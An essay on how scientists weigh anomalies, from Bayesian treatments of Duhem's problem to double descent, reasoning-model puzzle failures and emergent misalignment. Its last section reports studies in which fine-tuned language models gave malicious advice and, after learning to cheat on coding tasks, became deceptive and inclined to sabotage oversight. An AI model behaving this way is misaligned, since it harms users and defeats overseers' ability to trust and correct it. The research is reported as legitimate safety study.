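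| Probability of the anomaly if the core theory is false | Core theory afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.15 |

In the top row, the anomaly *raises* confidence in the theory, because it would be even more surprising if the theory were false. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) gives a real example. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. The result differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and physicists could find neither an error in the simple calculation nor a disturbance that would explain the discrepancy. They still took the experiment as strong support for the idea, because without such currents they would have had little reason to expect anything like the observed effect. Relativistic quantum mechanics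 later explained the missing factor.

Salmon thinks scientists usually can't estimate how probable the evidence would be if a theory were false. The hypothesis that the theory is false, which philosophers call the catchall, covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of yet. To say how well the catchall explains an anomaly, a scientist would have to guess how science will develop.

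Salmon's way out is to compare two definite theories and ignore the catchall:

P(T₁ | E) ÷ P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) ÷ P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) ÷ P(E | T₂)]

Once there are two theories, we can compare how probable the evidence is under each. Suppose a physicist in 1915 considered Newton's theory fifty times as probable as Einstein's, but thought the observed motion of Mercury was a hundred times as likely under Einstein's. After taking that observation into account, the physicist should have considered Einstein's theory twice as probable as Newton's. Before Einstein, there was no definite rival to put into the formula, so the same observation could not be used in this calculation.

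Salmon agrees with Kuhn that scientists abandon an old theory only when they have a rival to replace it. His formula gives a better reason for this than Kuhn's remark that a person without a paradigm has stopped doing science. Without a rival, nobody can say with much precision how strongly an anomaly counts against the theory, though that doesn't justify full confidence in it.

The comparison also doesn't show whether *either* theory is true. In 1831 the Scottish physicist David Brewster pointed out that some gases block light of one precise colour but let through light of almost the same colour. He thought this counted against the wave theory, but the theory he preferred, in which light consists of particles, could not explain it either. Because it was an anomaly for both theories, it gave physicists little reason to switch from one to the other. Salmon observes that, with hindsight, the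 catchall (the hypothesis that neither theory is true) looked very strong. The dark lines Brewster had found in the spectrum turned out to be closely connected with the problems that brought down classical physics around 1900.

### The moon's acceleration

In 1979, Jon Dorling applied Bayes' rule to a historical anomaly. The moon appears to be speeding up very slowly, and the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory. Scientists regarded his result as a triumph. In the mid-nineteenth century, the English astronomer John Couch Adams found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers hardly doubted Newton's theory. Instead, they gave up the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter. If the tides slow the earth's rotation, the day becomes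 longer and the moon seems to move faster.

Dorling asked whether this was reasonable or merely loyal. He gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, as in the example above, but he also estimated how well the rivals to Newton's theory could explain the observation. Most of them had just as much trouble with it, so he judged that the observation was 50 times more likely if the tides mattered than if Newton was wrong and the tides were negligible. The probability of Newton's theory then falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

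In the 1982 paper, Dorling reported that the high starting probability of Newton's theory mattered less than he had thought. With the starting values reversed, the theory's probability falls only from 0.6 to 0.56, while the auxiliary hypothesis still drops from 0.9 to 0.067. This result is mostly due to the lack of good rival explanations.

Dorling thought the social sciences are usually different, because plausible rivals are easy to find. His example is Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, which seriously damaged Marx's theory because most rival theories would have predicted this. Everyday beliefs are often in the same position. When a company's promises don't come true, the idea that the company was exaggerating comes to mind immediately and explains the failure well. Everyday beliefs therefore usually have better rivals as well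 as a thinner track record, and both are reasons to give them up sooner than a physicist gives up a theory.

### Checking the auxiliary

Mayo thinks Dorling's calculation describes the astronomers' verdict without justifying it. If the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary are swapped, the same formula counts the anomaly against Newton's theory instead. She also doubts that anyone could justify a starting probability of 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for all the theories nobody has yet considered. Dorling had already addressed part of this objection by trying other values for the auxiliary, from a little under a half to about 0.99. At every value, the anomaly still counted mostly against the auxiliary. But he chose the range himself, and his estimate for the rivals is also a judgment.

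Mayo's own solution is to test the auxiliary separately. In 1919 one set of eclipse measurements disagreed with Einstein's prediction about the bending of light. Arthur Eddington, who believed Einstein, blamed distortion in a mirror. His belief only made his opponents more suspicious, but a detailed analysis of the data showed that the mirror was at fault. Mayo argues that until scientists have such evidence, they should sometimes leave the question of blame open. On her view, the lunar anomaly alone showed only that astronomers could not rule out tidal friction. That is a much weaker conclusion than a probability of 0.997 that tidal friction or something similar was responsible.

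Her criticism is a good reason not to trust the exact figures, but the formula still shows why checking auxiliaries matters. Suppose that independent tests had raised the probability of the auxiliary in the illustrative example from 0.6 to 0.95 before the anomaly appeared. The anomaly would then have reduced the probability of the core theory from 0.90 to 0.31, a larger drop than three anomalies with unchecked auxiliaries produced. For someone with limited time, one careful check may be more useful than a longer list of anomalies.

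### Which anomalies deserve the work?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds another sign of a pressing anomaly to Kuhn's: the anomaly casts doubt on a widely used piece of equipment, so researchers can't continue with confidence until they have dealt with it.

Some of these signs bear on whether the theory is false. For example, if good researchers have long failed to resolve an anomaly, they have probably checked many of the obvious explanations that would leave the theory intact. Others mainly concern what is at stake. Calendar reform made errors in Ptolemy's astronomy more urgent to fix, but it did not make the theory less probable. Both matter when deciding whether to investigate, and an anomaly that barely changes a belief can still deserve attention if the belief is important enough.

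Kuhn offered his signs as typical examples rather than a rule. The case of the moon's perigee supports his caution, because Europe's best mathematical physicists struggled with it for decades and Newton's theory still turned out to be sound.

### What laboratories do with surprises

In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar (1997) describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He recorded their weekly meetings because he found that scientists often couldn't remember afterwards how an idea had developed. He and his student Lisa Baker examined four meetings of one laboratory that had produced many surprises. The scientists reported 22 expected results, 18 unexpected results, and 30 results from exploratory experiments in which they had made no prediction.

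Dunbar and Baker counted 176 exchanges about unexpected results and 23 about expected ones, and 12 of the 18 unexpected results led someone to propose a new hypothesis. But early in a project, the scientists ignored an unexpected result if it conflicted only with an auxiliary hypothesis that they had adopted to make the experiment work. They paid attention if it conflicted with a central assumption of the field. Late in a project, they paid attention in either case.

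*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein, Green and Dunbar, 2004) is a larger analysis, covering twelve meetings in three laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of the results contradicted their predictions. They first blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these, and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27, or 12 percent.

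The scientists then followed up 154 of the 223 results and got the inconsistent finding again in 84 cases. This time they offered theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84 (61 percent) and still blamed the method for the other 33. In interviews, they said they had been cautious at first because experiments often go wrong for uninteresting reasons. *The Cycle of Doubt* (2025), a study of how scientists cope with failures in producing data, likewise describes many ways that sample preparation, chemical synthesis and operating instruments can fail.

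This is roughly the approach in the worked example. When experiments often go wrong, a single surprise should mostly reduce confidence in the method. If the same result recurs when the experiment is repeated, a one-off mistake becomes a less likely explanation, and confidence in the theory should fall further. But repeating the experiment with the same faulty instrument can reproduce the same error, so it helps that some of the follow-up experiments used modified methods or appropriate controls.

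Fugelsang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 32 people who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. When the researchers' description of the pill made an effect on mood implausible, participants at first gave too little weight to strong evidence that it worked. They gave that evidence more weight as the number of patients rose from 10 to 40.

The laboratory figures come from a few successful groups in one science, and the theories involved were mostly about particular genes and mechanisms rather than whole paradigms. The figures also record what the scientists concluded, not whether their conclusions were right. The laboratories did not follow up 69 of the 223 inconsistent results, and we cannot tell from the study how many of those were real discoveries.

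## Have surprises in deep learning and language models called for a new paradigm?

Deep learning is a good test of these ideas because its results often surprise the people who produce them. It is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, programs with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

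Researchers have been surprised that very large networks work well on new data, that language models fail at some easy tasks, and that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in general. They have largely explained the success of large networks and the spread of bad behaviour with ideas they already had. The failures at easy tasks are harder to judge because the models kept improving while people argued about the failures.

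### Large networks that should have failed

A model with too few parameters can't capture the pattern in its training data. One with too many can overfit, which means it fits the random noise in the data as well as the pattern, and then it does badly on new examples. Textbooks therefore drew the error on new data as a U-shaped curve that falls as the model grows and then rises again. One standard textbook warned that a model with no errors on its training data "will typically generalize poorly".

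By the 2010s, engineers routinely ignored this advice. They trained networks big enough to fit every training example and still got accurate predictions on new ones. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could even memorise images with random labels. The networks therefore had enough capacity to overfit, yet they generalised well when trained on correct labels.

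Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured what happens as a model grows past the point where it fits its data perfectly. In one experiment, they trained a simple model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of features it could use. As they added features, the error on new images at first followed the U-shaped curve described in textbooks, falling and then rising. It peaked at 10,000 features, when the model had just enough to fit every training image and was useless for recognising new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. They called this pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees.

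Their explanation is that a model with barely enough parameters has to bend wildly to pass through every point. A larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and the training method tends to pick a smooth fit with small coefficients. When they fitted ten points, the overall size of the coefficients on their measure was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

Belkin and colleagues also suggested why so few people had noticed. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Researchers also penalised complicated solutions or stopped training early, both of which flatten the peak. These routine precautions hid the anomaly, much as the standard nitric oxide test hid oxygen.

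Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required a new theory. Double descent was in print by 1989, and simple linear models show it too. The theories that seemed to predict overfitting judge a model by the whole range of patterns it *could* fit. Another approach, with roots in the 1980s, looks at the particular solution that training finds:

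R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ × √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

Here h is the solution, R(h) is its expected error on new data, and R̂(h) is its average error on n training examples. P(h) is the probability assigned to h before anyone sees the data, and Δ is the width of the range of possible errors. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so even a network with a billion parameters can have a useful guarantee if simple solutions get high probabilities in advance and training finds one. Researchers can measure simplicity by compressing the trained network and checking the file size. For one network with millions of parameters, a similar calculation guaranteed an error of at most 16.6 percent on a standard image test, with 95 percent confidence.

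If Wilson is right, the anomaly counted against the auxiliary assumption that the number of parameters measures a model's complexity, and the core theory of statistical learning survived. His case is strong, but a theory that can accommodate a result is less impressive than one that led people to expect it. Wilson accepts that researchers had not widely absorbed these formulas, and that useful versions for large networks became apparent only later. The formulas also don't explain why larger networks seem to favour simpler solutions, which he calls "a fascinating open question".

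Researchers are still working out the details of double descent. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) examines a version in which the error falls, rises and falls again as training continues, rather than as the network grows.

The paradigm did change in Kuhn's narrower sense, because the large neural network became the model solution that students imitate. But researchers returned to neural networks mainly because, in 2012, one beat the leading alternatives by a wide margin at recognising images. The theoretical anomaly attracted most of its attention after this practical success.

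### Language models and the Tower of Hanoi

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. By early 2025 they did well on difficult mathematics tests, so it was natural to expect them to solve simple puzzles.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested this on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and eight take 255. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the lists.

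Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks but began to fail at eight. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size that the models could no longer solve, the models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. They did no better when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

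The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the study "pretty devastating". He has argued since 1998 that neural networks handle cases that resemble their training data but tend to break down on others, and he thought the puzzle results confirmed this. He considered models like these very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

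Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, attributed the models' failures to the test. Apple's team had marked models wrong on river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, long lists of moves also run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models did very well, though he ran few trials.

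These were sensible challenges to auxiliary assumptions, and Apple's team checked them. The revised study leaves out the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, but the models still break down at around eight disks, where a full answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the failures begin well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, which stopping early wouldn't explain. Random slips at a steady rate don't explain the pattern either. A slip every 40 moves or so would spoil about half of five-disk solutions, but Claude got nearly all of those right.

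Part of the reported collapse therefore came from the test, and the part that was real is weak evidence for a fundamental barrier. If a person could program the solution for 15 disks but lost track while reciting the 255 moves for eight, they would seem to have trouble keeping track of the disks, and few people would conclude that they can't reason. Marcus admits that many people also fail with eight disks, but he argues that people invented computers to overcome such limits, so a general AI should be reliable as well. Reliability is a fair demand to make of a product, but that doesn't show that better versions will fail to meet it.

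### Would later success count?

Two months before Apple's study, Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) made a more careful argument from similar failures. One involved a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three gaps. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves, and pieces disappeared from its diagrams and later reappeared. GPT-4.5 wrongly described its 30-move solution as the shortest, when 15 moves are enough. But when Sotala began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable method, then wrote a program and found the 15-move answer.

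Other failures did not involve puzzles. Models told to ask exactly one question at a time kept asking several. In a story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, and Claude later had her touch the object as if she were still wearing the jacket.

Sotala found each failure surprising given everything else the models could do. Their training should already have been enough for such tasks, so the failures suggested that the models could not generalise well to new situations. AI companies could easily train a model on the essay's particular tasks, so Sotala wrote that later success on them would provide "zero evidence" that the models could reach AGI.

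The reasoning is mostly sound, though it may sound like a theory that rules nothing out. Suppose a later model would pass the tasks with a probability of 0.9 even if it had the limitation, because its makers had trained it on them, and with a probability of 0.99 if it didn't. Passing would then multiply the odds against the limitation by only 1.1, which is very little evidence but more than none. Sotala also said it would be persuasive if larger models' generalisation started improving again at the rate it once had.

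But the argument doesn't apply to models that predate the essay. Sotala later tried the sliding puzzle on o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024, and it found the answer by writing a search program. Because o1 could not have been trained on the essay, its success was evidence that the failure was less general than it looked.

A commenter pointed out that people had often named something language models could not do, only for new models to do it a few months later. Sotala replied that people had just as regularly taken each new set of benchmark scores as proof of real reasoning, then run into the same kinds of failure. Others objected that people have these weaknesses too. Students who learn to solve a puzzle often fail to recognise it when the names and appearances change.

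Sotala did change one estimate, the essay's 70 percent confidence that reasoning models would not alter the overall picture. A commenter argued that longer reasoning might let models catch such mistakes, and Sotala tried to imagine how. A model could learn to check repeatedly whether anything it had written was strange or contradicted something earlier. Sotala's confidence then fell to 30 percent at most, without any new observation, because Sotala had thought of a plausible way the theory could be false. People find this the hardest part of applying Bayes' rule.

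A fair test of Sotala's prediction that models will keep showing puzzling gaps would use tasks that no developer had seen, either kept private or generated at random. It would need many tasks, because the prediction is too easy to satisfy with one example. The testers should say in advance how many failures would count as support, and give the same tasks to people.

Whether a model solves a problem can also depend on the wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports how 21 models answered school mathematics problems in several wordings. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18 percent of the problems it had originally solved, and solved at least one rewording of 64 percent of those it had originally failed. A single failure is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a single success is imperfect evidence that the model has it.

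Sotala's essay described o1 repeatedly losing at tic-tac-toe to the same trap, and a commenter later found that the reasoning version of GPT-5 blocked it. Sotala's argument allows for that, since tic-tac-toe was on the published list. Another commenter described Claude Opus 4 marking messages as breaking a ten-sentence limit because they had *fewer* than ten. That is the kind of new gap Sotala predicted, though a single case proves little. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 both date from 2025, so neither comment describes the best models of late 2026.

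Whether progress in language models required a new paradigm depends partly on which of Kuhn's senses of the word one uses. There is a good case that it did in the narrower sense. Developers once improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. They now also reward models for correct answers, let them reason at length and give them tools such as programming languages and proof checkers. Even Shojaee and colleagues wrote that reasoning models suggested "a potential paradigm shift".

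The case against a new paradigm is stronger for the period since April 2025. Reasoning models were already on sale when Sotala wrote, and several commenters predicted that longer reasoning, better memory and more tools would be enough. Much of what followed looks like normal science, since there was no general loss of confidence in language models and no rival approach replaced them. Companies keep many of their methods secret, though, so there could have been a breakthrough that outsiders don't know about. Sotala also never defined how large an improvement would have to be to count as a breakthrough, so both sides can claim to have been right.

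### A bad habit that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers asked each model 44 test questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly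 wrong advice.

The result is surprising because people describe the training as "producing insecure code" and the effect as "being generally evil", and nothing in the first description suggests the second. The model's internal categories might connect the two, so Wang and colleagues examined those categories.

Their experiments first weakened two simpler explanations. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned in much the same way, which made it less likely that the extra training had caused the problem by undoing the model's safety training. Misalignment also appeared when the researchers supplied no answers to copy and only rewarded a model for giving wrong ones, so it was less likely that the model had absorbed a hidden attitude from bad answers written by another model.

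Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten had especially strong effects, and the most powerful corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A "bad boy" persona even appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models.

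On this account, a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character. Training it on harmful answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and those characters behave badly in other ways too. This also helps to explain why 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment after the insecure-code training.

Researchers devised this explanation after seeing the result, so its fit with the result is only modest support. The steering experiments are better evidence, because they could have failed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues got similar results in four other models, where strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories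 about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona pattern before any harmful training and compares its effects with those of random patterns. These steps address the possible objection that the persona is just a label for whatever the harmful training created.

The effects of bad training do not always spread to all of a model's behaviour, however. When Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Researchers also disagree about what happens to the personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its personas distinct, rather than just moving it towards the bad ones. The paper proposes an experiment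 to separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a model on harmful examples while forcing it to keep its other personas intact. If the model still became malicious, the collapse of its personas could not be the whole explanation.

The dispute is now about how personas produce emergent misalignment, and both sides use the same tools and have much the same picture of what a language model learns. Kuhn considered a discovery complete once the anomaly had become expected. Researchers who accept the persona account have almost come to expect emergent misalignment, and they did not have to give up an earlier paradigm to do so.
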